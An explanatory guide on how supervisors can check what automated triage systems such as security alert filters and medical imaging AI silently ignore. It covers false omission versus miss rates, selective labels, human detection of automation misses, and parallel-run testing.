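# How Supervisors Can Check What an Automated System Has Learned to Ignore

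## What it means for a system to ignore routine cases

Hospitals, security teams, law firms and social media companies receive more material than their staff can look at, and most of it is routine, such as normal scans, harmless alerts, irrelevant documents and acceptable posts. Many of them now use software that learns from past cases what routine material looks like and then stops showing it to people. This can save most of the work, but it relies on the assumption that the hidden cases really are routine, which nobody tests during daily work. Supervisors, the people responsible for such a system, have to find a way to test that assumption.

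The *ignored set* is all the cases that the system has cleared, closed, suppressed or filtered out, so that no person looks at them by default. Someone could usually still open these cases, but nobody is assigned to do so. An *escalated case* is one that the system passes to a person. A *miss* is a case in the ignored set that the system should have escalated.

People have long written filters by hand, such as a rule that suppresses every alert from a certain backup program. Anyone can read the rule and argue with it. A learned filter is instead derived from data, often millions of past cases, and there may be no written statement of what it ignores.

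Ignoring is easy to recognise when a program clears a mammogram that no radiologist reads, or when one program closes a security alert raised by another as harmless. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* (August 2026) presents a small language model that, according to the company, lets more benign alerts close automatically. Ignoring is less obvious when software scores every item and people work down from the top, because they never reach the bottom of the list even though nobody has declared those items harmless. Some systems make the cut-off explicit. Pinterest's content filter, described in *PinSieve* (2026), automatically passes the lowest-ranked share of items.

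A system can also check a source less often. Kavaler, Hudson and Bierma, in *Exploiting Time and Subject Locality for Fast, Efficient, and Understandable Alert Triage*, tried this on about 610,000 security alerts at Sandia National Labs. Analysts inspect some of the alerts, and the software copies their verdicts to the skipped ones, which neither the analysts nor the software examines. In one version, analysts inspect every other alert on a given subject. This halved the work and still caught 97.2% of the alerts that deserved attention. In another, they inspect as little as 1% of each batch, but always at least one alert, and go through the whole batch if the sample contains mixed verdicts. This cut the inspection work by 92% and caught 99.1%, because only about 3 in 10,000 batches at Sandia contained both harmless and suspicious alerts.

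### The arithmetic of an ignored set

Suppose a system receives 100,000 cases a month, and 400 of them matter, meaning a person ought to see them. The system ignores 80,000 cases, including 40 that matter.

| | Matter | Routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 360 | 19,640 | 20,000 |
| Ignored | 40 | 79,960 | 80,000 |
| Total | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |

The *prevalence*, the share of all cases that should reach a person, is 400 out of 100,000, or 0.4%. Two different error rates describe the same 40 misses:

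- The *false omission rate* divides the misses by all ignored cases: 40 / 80,000 = 0.05%.
- The *miss rate* divides them by all the cases that should have reached a person: 40 / 400 = 10%. *Recall* is one minus this, here 90%.

A vendor who reports that 99.95% of ignored cases were routine and a critic who complains that the system loses one important case in ten are both right. A simple identity connects the two rates:

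false omission rate = miss rate × prevalence / share of cases ignored

With the numbers above, the false omission rate is 0.10 × 0.004 / 0.80 = 0.0005, or 0.05%. It is this low mainly because important cases are rare, which keeps the rate small almost regardless of how good the system is. Software that discarded 80,000 cases at random would lose about 320 of the 400 important ones, but 99.6% of what it discarded would still be routine. The 0.05% rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the 0.4% expected from discarding cases at random.

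Overall accuracy is misleading because it can favor a system that ignores every case. In the example, such a system would get 99,600 of 100,000 cases right, making it 99.6% accurate, while the system described gets 360 + 79,960 right and is 80.3% accurate. The same problem occurs with real data. Kavaler and colleagues point out that closing every alert at Sandia would have been 94.87% accurate, with a recall of zero.

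Which error rate to ask for depends on the purpose. A supervisor can use the false omission rate to estimate how many ignored cases a check will have to open to find a miss (here, 2,000 on average). The miss rate measures how much of the job the system is failing to do, and people tend to leave it out.

### Carbon Filter

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products monitor an organisation's computers and raise an alert whenever events match a rule for suspicious behaviour. Most of the alerts are false. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Broadcom built to reduce the number of alerts. It reports that one large customer of Broadcom's EDR product received between 38 and 82 million alerts a day over one week.

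Carbon Filter groups alerts by command line, the text that launched the program behind each alert. The method relies on the assumption that a few ordinary programs, repeatedly launched in the same way, produce most of the false alerts, and that an attacker who abuses one of them will generally have to launch it in an unusual way. The software converts each command line into a short digest, with similar lines getting similar digests, and then clusters the digests. It grouped a month of data, about 102 million alerts, into 16,299 clusters, and 1,638 of those contained more than half of the alerts.

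When a new alert comes in, the software looks for the nearest cluster. Because attackers imitate legitimate activity, it also compares 28 security features of the alert, such as the program's digital signature and the user's name, with what is normal for that cluster. It classifies the alert as false only if every feature fits. An alert that matches no cluster instead gets a rarity score, based on how often its command line, and its pairing of a program with the one that launched it, appeared in the last seven days on the device, in the organisation and across all customers. In the tests, alerts that scored 0.5 or more stayed in the analysts' queue.

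Most of this machinery models what is common, but common alerts can be malicious. The developers expect popular attack techniques to form clusters of their own in time. They mark a cluster as contaminated only after someone finds a malicious alert in it, and new alerts in that cluster then go to the scoring step. They also concede that the system may have difficulty with an attack like the SolarWinds compromise, which imitated normal behaviour in nearly every respect.

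Carbon Filter's headline result is that it removed 82% of the alerts that human experts had labelled false. This figure measures saved work. It doesn't show how the system handles attacks, since a program that deleted every alert would score 100%. Checking that requires the system's results on labelled malicious alerts. Oliver and colleagues had two sets of these, one from Broadcom's Threat Analysis Unit, which writes the detection rules, and one from its Managed Detection and Response team, which handles alerts for customers.

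| Test set | False alerts removed | Malicious alerts removed | Distinct malicious alerts in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat Analysis Unit | 82.5% | 0 of 108 | 32 |
| Managed Detection and Response | 84% | 58 of 1,003 | 88 |

The miss rate was zero on one set and just under 6% on the other. The last column matters because attacks were far more common among the labelled alerts than in real traffic, and the developers corrected for this by duplicating alerts until the proportions looked realistic, which added no evidence. A system with a true miss rate of several percent would fairly often miss none of 32 attacks. If the 32 are treated as independent draws, the result is compatible at 95% confidence with any miss rate up to about 9%. The Threat Analysis Unit set also leaves out alerts on which the reviewers disagreed, and those were presumably among the harder ones.

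The introduction to the same paper gives a much lower figure, stating that the system misclassifies 0.1% or less of malicious alerts. The results don't support this as a miss rate. The second test removed 68,381 alerts, of which 58 (0.08%) were malicious. That percentage is the false omission rate, the share of removed alerts that were malicious, whereas the miss rate is the share of malicious alerts that were removed. The mistake was probably unintentional, since the two rates are easy to confuse.

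The conference version of *Carbon Filter* (Inam, Oliver and colleagues, 2025) reports that thousands of customers now use the system. Its abstract repeats the 82% figure but gives no figure for missed attacks.

### Why the misses stay out of sight

False alarms affect people who can complain about them. In the running example, reviewers open 20,000 escalated cases a month and find that 19,640 of them were a waste of time. Oliver and colleagues report that security analysts spend more than half their time on false alerts. Analysts call the result alert fatigue, and vendors compete to relieve it.

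The 40 misses receive no human verdict, because people review only the cases the system escalates. A supervisor who asks for the system's record will therefore see 20,000 verdicts and no known misses. The record would look the same if the ignored cases included no important ones, or 4,000. Each miss is a *silent failure*, one that produces no alarm or other signal to the supervisor. By themselves, the verdicts establish only that at least 360 cases mattered. The 80,000 ignored cases could in principle include anywhere from 0 to 80,000 more, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 99.6%.

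Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term, with bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant, so the known outcomes depend on the judges' choices and don't represent defendants in general. The paper's remedy relies on some judges being more lenient than others, so it can't be applied to a single filter with one fixed cut-off, which has no such variation.

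The missing labels also hide one kind of error from a supervisor. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a small-loans company that wanted to automate its decisions. Repayment records showed whether the software was right to reject applicants the loan officers had approved, but there were no such records for applicants the software would have approved and the officers had refused. Similarly, a supervisor can tell that a system escalates too much, because reviewers keep marking escalated cases as routine, but can't tell from the same record that it escalates too little. A team that tunes its filter on this evidence alone will only find reasons to ignore more cases.

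Retraining on the same record can make matters worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a deliberately extreme example. Every case is positive, but nine in ten have a feature value that puts them below the model's cut-off, so the model receives labels only for the remaining tenth. Retraining on that tenth pushes the model towards its most extreme setting, where it assigns the unseen nine-tenths the highest probability it can of being negative. Training on all the labels would have settled at the opposite end of the range.

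In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms, using only patients whom doctors had sent for catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Among tested patients, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77 at predicting who would need a stent or bypass. Among untested patients, they scored 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days, which is worse than random guessing.

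This happens because of how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking trace goes for catheterisation only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood test. Normal traces can therefore go along with disease among tested patients, and a model that never sees the symptoms learns to treat normal traces as a sign of disease. The comparison is imperfect because untested patients have no catheterisation results, so the 30-day events serve as a stand-in. Selection also doesn't ruin every model. Models trained at another hospital on types of heart attack that tend to show on the trace scored 0.68 to 0.71 among untested patients but only about 0.63 among tested ones, so anyone choosing models by their scores on tested patients would have chosen the wrong ones. The general problem has an older name in medicine, verification bias.

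Even a good test can depend on complete labels. Kavaler and colleagues could report that checking every other alert caught 97.2% of the important ones because Sandia's analysts had already inspected all the alerts. Once analysts skip half the alerts, nobody can recompute that figure from the new records.

Some misses do surface later, when the patient comes back with symptoms or an investigator finds the intruder. The Hacker News (2026) reported one security vendor's figures on machines that forensic scans had confirmed as compromised. For 51% of them, the EDR product had already marked the threat as "mitigated". The vendor has an interest in this figure, and because it covers only compromised machines, it doesn't show how often a closed ticket is wrong. Still, it took a separate scan to find these infections, because the product's own records showed them as resolved.

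Learning theorists study a simplified version of this problem called "apple tasting", in which a learner finds out the correct answer only when it predicts "yes". *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that, in the easiest standard setting, any class of rules that can be learned with full feedback can also be learned under this restriction. But the learner still needs the feedback from its "yes" predictions, so with a filter, a person has to open some of the cases it would otherwise have ignored.

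## How often supervisors notice misses without help

Many organisations keep a person in charge of an automated system and expect that person to notice when it goes wrong. The US health-research agency AHRQ warns that this relies on people reviewing the system's output effectively and consistently, which they sometimes don't. Since the 1960s, researchers have measured how often people notice failures, usually by making a system fail in a simulator or a reading room and counting how many people react. The results depend heavily on the kind of failure, and misses are among the hardest to notice.

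### Pilots, operators and drivers

During an automatic landing approach, much of a pilot's job is to watch the autopilot. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a MITRE Corporation review of failure-detection research, describes a 1968 simulator study in which Vreuls and colleagues made the autopilot fail during final approach. Sometimes the autopilot slowly steered the aircraft off course, by a quarter of a degree per second, and pilots overlooked 5 of 216 such drifts, about 2%. At other times it stopped controlling the aircraft, and pilots overlooked 39 of 216 such failures, or 18%.

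Without a warning light, pilots took 15.7 seconds on average to notice an autopilot that had stopped working and 7.2 seconds to notice a drift. A caution light reduced the number of failures they overlooked. Some pilots noticed a failure but blamed the wrong axis of the aircraft's movement or disengaged the wrong one.

Later simulator work supports this. Gawron reports that when Beringer and Harris (1997) tested 24 pilots, they reacted within 1.1 to 4.9 seconds to a runaway roll servo, which tips the aircraft over at 12 to 15 degrees per second. They took between 12.7 seconds and more than four minutes to react to an attitude indicator that drifted slowly. People react faster when a failure makes a bigger change to what they are already looking at. A filter's miss is at the slow end of this range, because nothing on the supervisor's screen changes when it happens.

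*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 96 people monitored several automated displays at once. The displays were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they noticed fewer failures of either kind when the workload was high.

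A display's reliability made little difference to how well participants caught its failures. Eye tracking showed that this was because they divided their attention about equally among the displays, although one was wrong six times as often as another. Foroughi and colleagues call this system-wide trust, meaning that people form one opinion of the whole set-up rather than judging each part separately. Someone who oversees several filters may therefore have trouble telling which one is the worst just by watching them.

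Drivers did much better in a study of silent steering failures. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, put 20 staff and students of the University of Leeds in a simulated car that steered itself round a bend. At some point in each 15-second trial, the steering went wrong without any alert. Without intervention, the car would have reached the edge of the lane in about 2 to 20 seconds. Whenever drivers took over, the car was still in its lane, and they went on to leave the road in only 0.25% of trials. In about one trial in seven, they hadn't taken over by the end, mostly when the fault was too mild to have become urgent.

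The set-up made this easier than real supervision. Every trial contained a fault, so the drivers were waiting for one, and they could see through the windscreen that the car was drifting. Earlier research suggests that people react about one second later when they don't expect to have to take over. Mole and colleagues added that second to a model based on their data, which predicts that more than 75% of failures on the typical bends they considered would end with the car outside its lane.

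### Reliance and compliance

Research on warning systems, notably by Joachim Meyer, distinguishes *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is holding back when it doesn't. A nurse who runs to every beep is highly compliant, and one who never checks a quiet monitor relies on it heavily. The two aren't entirely independent, but a person can show much more of one than the other. Experience corrects compliance more than reliance, because people find out about false alarms but seldom about misses.

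Relying on the system's silence can also be sensible. In the example of the 80,000 ignored cases, anyone who assumed that a given case was routine would be right 99.95% of the time. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) summarises Meyer's work as suggesting that failing to respond because no warning came isn't necessarily an error, since checking everything may not be worthwhile. But although relying on silence is reasonable in each case, a supervisor who always does so will catch none of the system's misses.

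Alberdi and colleagues measured how the misses of computer-aided detection (CAD) software affect expert readers of mammograms. The software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A British trial had found that the software made no significant difference to readers' average performance, but its cases included few cancers that the software had missed. The researchers therefore selected 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer, so that the software had failed on 20 of the 30. Twenty readers who knew the software from the trial then reviewed the cases with its output.

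They recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the earlier trial. The cases might have been hard, so the researchers had 19 other readers review the same films without the software.

| What the software did with the cancer | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
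| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

The unmarked cancers were hard to spot, and readers also did far worse on them when they had the software. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, the figures for unmarked cancers become 33% and 54%.

The researchers didn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The group with the software also did somewhat worse on cancers the software had marked correctly, where it should have helped. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it could mean that these readers were a little weaker or more reluctant to recall anyone. However, the difference is much smaller than the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers, and the group with the software included more radiologists (12 of 20, against 6 of 19).

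The same readers correctly judged 94% of the unmarked normal cases, compared with 88% for readers without the software. So the absence of marks seems to have reassured them whether or not the woman had cancer.

This may happen because readers search an unmarked film less thoroughly, or because they find something ambiguous and decide that it can't be important if the software didn't mark it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* provides some evidence for the second explanation. In one of its experiments, people who had found a cancerous mass were more likely to call it benign when the software's mark was wrong, although the same laboratory has not seen this effect every time. The distinction matters for training because telling people to look harder only helps with the search.

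The readers also misjudged the software's performance. It missed 67% of the cancers in the new set, roughly double its miss rate in the earlier trial. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer of them were distracting.

Some systems label a case as clear instead of leaving it unmarked. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested both versions in four experiments with 152 people who had no medical training. Each participant looked at 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained an inserted image of a cancer, and the simulated software flagged 20 of the 30. The images it did not flag carried no message in two experiments and the message "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" in the other two.

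Participants missed more of the cancers that the software hadn't flagged than of those it had. This gap was wider, and participants missed more cancers overall, in the experiments where every image carried a message. That is a reason not to mark ignored cases as "cleared" if someone is supposed to review them critically later.

One of the four experiments had the opposite result, with more misses among the flagged cancers, and Patterson and Kunar have no explanation for it. Because none of the experiments included a condition without software, they can't separate the harm done when the software fails to flag a cancer from the help given by a correct flag. Alberdi and colleagues at least tried to separate the two in their study.

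### Complacency

Supervisors can also become complacent. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes *complacency* as when someone monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and performs worse as a result. In an experiment that Gawron summarises, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had participants do a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand while also looking out for engine malfunctions. People who checked the engines themselves detected 70% of the malfunctions. When automation did the checking and people only supervised it, they detected fewer than 40%. Pilots did better, but still detected fewer than 60%.

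This seems to happen because people's attention moves to the work they have to do by hand. According to Merritt and colleagues, the effect was strongest when the automation was highly and consistently reliable, and it didn't appear when participants had nothing else to do. Moving the automated task to the centre of the screen didn't fix it, so people can apparently have their eyes near a display without monitoring it. This is a problem for anyone running a good filter, because its developers aim for high, steady reliability and its supervisors nearly always have other work.

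Calling this complacency suggests that the supervisor is at fault, which isn't obvious. If a system hardly ever fails and other tasks are waiting, a supervisor can be rational to check it rarely. Merritt and colleagues note that some researchers infer complacency from a missed error, which is circular, and that others want to compare how often people check with how often it would be best to check. By the second standard, a supervisor may overlook a serious miss without having been complacent.

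Studies disagree on whether automation makes people worse monitors. Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots make simulated landings with no visibility, and varied which axes the autopilot controlled. The pilots overlooked failures only on axes they were flying by hand. Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found the opposite with a simpler tracking task, in which people who were steering noticed failures sooner than people who were watching. Gawron calls the literature sparse and contradictory.

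To reconcile them, Rouse (1981) proposed that doing a task by hand helps people notice failures if the controls give useful clues and the task leaves enough attention to use those clues. Steering in a simple tracking task meets both conditions, while landing blind takes up all of a pilot's attention. On this account, a filter that relieves overloaded staff could make them better at noticing problems, but only if they use some of the time saved to look at what the filter does.

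Inattention can't fully explain the misses. The mammogram readers had no competing task and were looking straight at the films, yet they did worse when the software marked nothing. A trial from November 2026 found something similar with an AI that was plainly broken.

### A trial in which the AI kept getting worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them still in their final year of medical school, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the sound wave shown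 on screen also came from a different recording than the one playing in the headphones, which gave participants another chance to notice that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They must have overridden some of the AI's errors, since they were more accurate than the AI in the last three blocks. They would have done better still without it. Half the participants had to answer before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not decline significantly.

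Afterwards, 6 of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked outright whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a change. By that time the AI had been wrong 20 times out of 40, including 10 times in a row.

Participants responded to the disagreements but seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Their average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, which left them neutral about a system that was now always wrong. Those who answered first also became less confident in their own unaided judgement, even though it was as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the machine.

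Participants in the trial all heard the blocks in the same order, so fatigue may have affected the results. Real systems rarely collapse this fast, and a slower decline would probably be harder to spot. Of the ten errors before the final block, seven were false alarms and three were misses, so the trial mainly tests whether people notice that a system is failing in general. The results don't show separately how often participants caught the misses. More than a third of the participants were students, but experience didn't affect the results.

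The trial also tested a popular form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. Participants in one group had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) had found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI, but this trial showed no sign of a benefit. In the last block, participants who answered first were 52% accurate, while those who saw the AI's answer straight away were 65% accurate. The size of that gap may be partly due to chance, because each group had 24 people and their scores varied widely.

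Searching for tumours gave a different result. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who searched a mammogram on their own, then saw the software's marks and could change their answer, missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks from the start. They missed slightly more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly (11% against 6%), so the gain must have come from cases where the software was wrong, which is where answering first failed to help the physicians. This may be because a tumour that someone has found is still visible on the screen when the software disagrees, while a faint murmur leaves more room for doubt.

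Either way, people can answer first only if they open the case. Answering first may improve the review of escalated cases or of a sample, but doing it for every ignored case would cancel the saving the organisation bought the filter to achieve.

### Evidence that people can be sceptical

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) found that four radiologists judged AI more harshly than they judged other radiologists. The four acted as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw the marks left by a first reader, which was an AI in half the cases and one of five other radiologists in the rest. The researchers told them which it was only half the time.

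After adjustment for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had gone first as when a colleague had. Second readers were thus more willing to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI than one from a colleague, which is evidence against the idea that people always defer to machines. They also corrected errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had gone first, compared with 13.6% when they didn't.

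However, the effect came mainly from false alarms. Across AI and human first readers, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but only 20 of 52 misses (38%). Both readers missed the other 32 cancers, even though the second reader examined every image and about one reading in five involved a cancer. Some of these cancers may have been too faint for anyone to find, so the 38% doesn't measure attentiveness alone.

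Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. This is probably the main reason the final decisions caught a smaller share of cancers when the AI read first (85.2%) than when a radiologist did (90.7%).

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports that people in an experiment on finding undersea threats accepted only about 25% of the machine's invalid calls and rejected about 20% of its valid ones. Like the correction of false alarms in breast screening, this is evidence about compliance. When a machine points at something harmless, people can look at it and disagree. A supervisor can infer little from this about what the same people do when the machine doesn't point at anything.

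Warnings may help somewhat. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* tested messages telling participants that the software was fallible. The original message had no effect, but a stronger one reduced over-reliance, including in an experiment with rarer cancers. A strong warning takes almost no effort, so supervisors have little reason not to give one, but it probably won't be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, includes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

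Sánchez classes all the evidence on over-reliance as coming from single studies or from studies with limited designs. The best evidence that screening with AI works is much stronger. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people, and required 44% less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed, were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 with standard reading.

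These results are compatible with people being bad at noticing a machine's misses, because a system that misses little can be safe even if no one would notice it missing more. The Swedish researchers learned that the arrangement was safe by using a comparison group and following the women up for later cancers, so they didn't depend on radiologists noticing errors during their daily work.

Sánchez also describes a case where routine use did not reveal a model's poor performance. Hospitals were already using the model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when an outside validation found an AUC of only 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

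### Why rare misses are harder still

People also miss a larger share of targets as those targets become rarer, as Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in laboratory searches. Patterson and Kunar, who review this work, report that Evans and colleagues found the same effect in expert mammographers in a clinical setting. Wolfe and Van Wert explain that when targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one.

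A working filter makes this worse. In the running example, 0.4% of all cases matter, but only 0.05% of the ignored ones do, because the system has already escalated most of the cases that matter. As the filter improves, misses become rarer, and a person becomes less likely to recognise one even when looking at it.

The experiments used much higher rates. The false omission rate that participants faced can be calculated for four of them.

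| Study | Cases passed over as normal | Misses among them | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | 16 per participant | 8 | 50% |
| Alberdi and colleagues (unmarked cases) | 27 per participant | 9 | 33% |
| Patterson and Kunar | 190 per participant | 10 | 5.3% |
| Sossavi and colleagues (AI and human first readers) | 1,050 readings | 52 | 5.0% |
| Running example | 80,000 a month | 40 | 0.05% |

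Researchers make misses more common in these studies because an experiment with one miss in 2,000 cases would take too long. Even the lowest miss rate in the studies is a hundred times that of the running example. If Wolfe's effect carries over, supervisors in ordinary use will catch a smaller share of misses than these participants did, though it is hard to judge how much smaller. Alberdi and colleagues cite research in which mammographers' accuracy in tests, where cancer was much more common than in the clinic, correlated only weakly with their accuracy in practice.

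Supervisors also see few misses when the rate is low. Someone who opened 100 ignored cases a day would come across a miss about once every 20 working days. If they recognised 38% of the misses they saw, as the second readers in the breast-screening study did, they would find one roughly every ten or eleven weeks. Four or five a year is too few to judge a system's miss rate reliably or to notice that it has doubled.

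### When the case is out of sight

In most of these experiments, participants still had the case in front of them. The mammogram was on the viewer whether or not the software had marked it, the heart sound played in full whatever the AI's answer, and drivers could see the road. The results therefore describe how well people catch a miss when they can see or hear what the system missed.

Supervisors notice none of the misses in cases that nobody opens, except those that surface later through their consequences. More careful staff, strong warnings and a healthy distrust of AI can't improve on this, because they only affect how people judge the cases they see. Some other procedure has to bring ignored cases back, such as a random draw from the ignored set, a follow-up of what happened to the patients, or a separate scan like the one that found infections in machines whose threats were supposedly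 "mitigated".

A reviewer who reopens a missed case may still not recognise it. If reviewers reread all 80,000 ignored cases in the example and caught misses at the 38% rate, they would find about 15 of the 40 and report a false omission rate of 0.02%, when the true rate is 0.05%. Any check that depends on people rereading ignored cases will tend to make the system look better than it is, unless it also measures how many misses the reviewers overlook.

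## Testing the system before people stop reviewing

Misses are easiest to measure while people still review everything, because people have judged every case the system would have hidden. An organisation should first define which misses matter and set the miss rate it can tolerate. It should then run the system alongside full human review, choose the threshold below which the system may ignore cases, and only then withdraw review. If it sees the results before settling the definition and the rate, it can usually find ones that the system happens to meet.

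### Which misses matter

The definition of a miss can greatly change the measured error rate. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI model for a year on 63,083 chest X-rays from five British hospital sites. The model called 12,422 of them (20%) normal. According to the radiologists' reports, about 6% of those films, roughly 750, showed some abnormality. Experts then reviewed the disagreements, set aside 412 cases that the report-labelling software had got wrong, and concluded that the AI had missed something clinically significant 31 times.

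Without the labelling mistakes, the AI made either about 340 errors or 31, depending on whether an old healed fracture counts. The smaller number is probably the relevant one for a system that decides who sees a doctor, but it depends on experts' judgement of cases they already know to be disagreements. It is safer to write down beforehand which findings count, and to have experts grade them without knowing whether the AI or a radiologist missed them.

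The miss rate also depends on the denominator. Storey and colleagues report a clinically significant miss rate of 0.05%, which is 31 divided by all 63,083 films. But a miss presumably means a film that the AI wrongly called normal, and it called only 12,422 films normal. Dividing by those gives a false omission rate of 0.25%, or one film in 400 instead of one in 2,000. Dividing by all films can hide a high error rate among the normal calls. A model that called only 1,000 of the 63,083 films normal and made 31 clinically significant misses would also score 0.05%. Neither percentage is a miss rate in the strict sense, which would divide the misses by the number of films with clinically significant abnormalities.

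The same confusion can arise with an earlier British study, *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023). Its software wrongly cleared 36 films, which is 0.77% of all films but about 4% of those it called normal. Auditing radiologists considered none of the 36 errors clinically significant. But the software cleared only about 930 films, and finding no significant misses in that many is compatible at 95% confidence with a rate of up to about 0.3%. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the 31 significant misses in the later study.

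### Fixing a tolerable rate

Setting a limit on the false omission rate isn't enough, as two studies of software that sorts chest X-rays without a radiologist show. Both are among the 11 studies reviewed in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026).

| | Indian multi-site study | East Kent hospitals, UK |
|---|---|---|
| Films cleared | 1,010,825 | 390 |
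| Abnormal films among them | 1,011 | 3 |
| All abnormal films | 3,033 | 500 |
| False omission rate | 0.10% | 0.77% |
| Miss rate | 33% | 0.6% |

A hospital that accepted any false omission rate below 0.5% would approve the system that missed a third of the abnormal films and reject the one that missed 3 in 500. The Indian figure is low because only 0.3% of the films there were abnormal, compared with half in East Kent. (The reviewers had to reconstruct these counts from published accuracy figures, so they are approximate.)

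It makes more sense to start from the miss rate supervisors can tolerate and work back to the false omission rate. In the example of 100,000 cases a month, 400 of which matter, suppose they can tolerate missing 5%, or 20 cases. If the system ignores 80,000 cases, its false omission rate can't exceed 20 / 80,000, or 0.025%. Supervisors can compare later checks of the ignored set with this limit, which changes whenever prevalence or the share of ignored cases changes.

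Another approach is to compare the system with current practice, since people miss things too. Clinical trials do this with a *noninferiority margin*, the largest loss that the investigators will accept. The new method passes only if the data rule out a loss bigger than the margin. Statistics can't determine the right margin. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) decline to propose one for mammography because it depends on the institution's tolerance for risk, the law, staffing and what patients want.

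### Running the system in parallel

In a *parallel run*, the system sorts cases while people still review all of them. Hospitals also call this a silent trial or shadow mode. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in the British health service, in which radiologists and other clinicians could not see the AI's output. The hospital then used the results to configure the system and to write its safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough to use.

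Reviewers shouldn't see the system's output during the test, because it would influence the verdicts used to test it. Alberdi and colleagues showed that mammogram readers found fewer cancers when the software had left them unmarked, so showing reviewers the output during a parallel run would tend to hide the system's misses.

A parallel run also tests whether exams reach the system. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran an AI in the background at a Scottish screening service where two people read every mammogram. An old coding error ended the mammographers' computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, never reached the AI. A test on archived images would not have revealed this fault. The software also rejected about 10% of the exams it did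 receive because they fell outside its intended use. None of this put the women at risk, because people were still reading every exam.

The design let the researchers try many arrangements on the same women. They specified 17 workflows in advance, using four thresholds set by the vendor, and worked out from the stored results what each would have done. In one, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that nothing was wrong. This would have saved 37% of the reading work without losing any of the 106 cancers that routine reading found. (Each exam would still have had one human reader, so this workflow had no ignored set in the strict sense.)

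Missing none of 106 cases is a good result, but at 95% confidence the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.8%. Although the evaluation covered 10,889 women, only those 106 cases determine how precisely it measured the miss rate. An organisation planning a parallel run should therefore estimate how many important cases it will include. If the problem is rare, the run may need to last a year or more.

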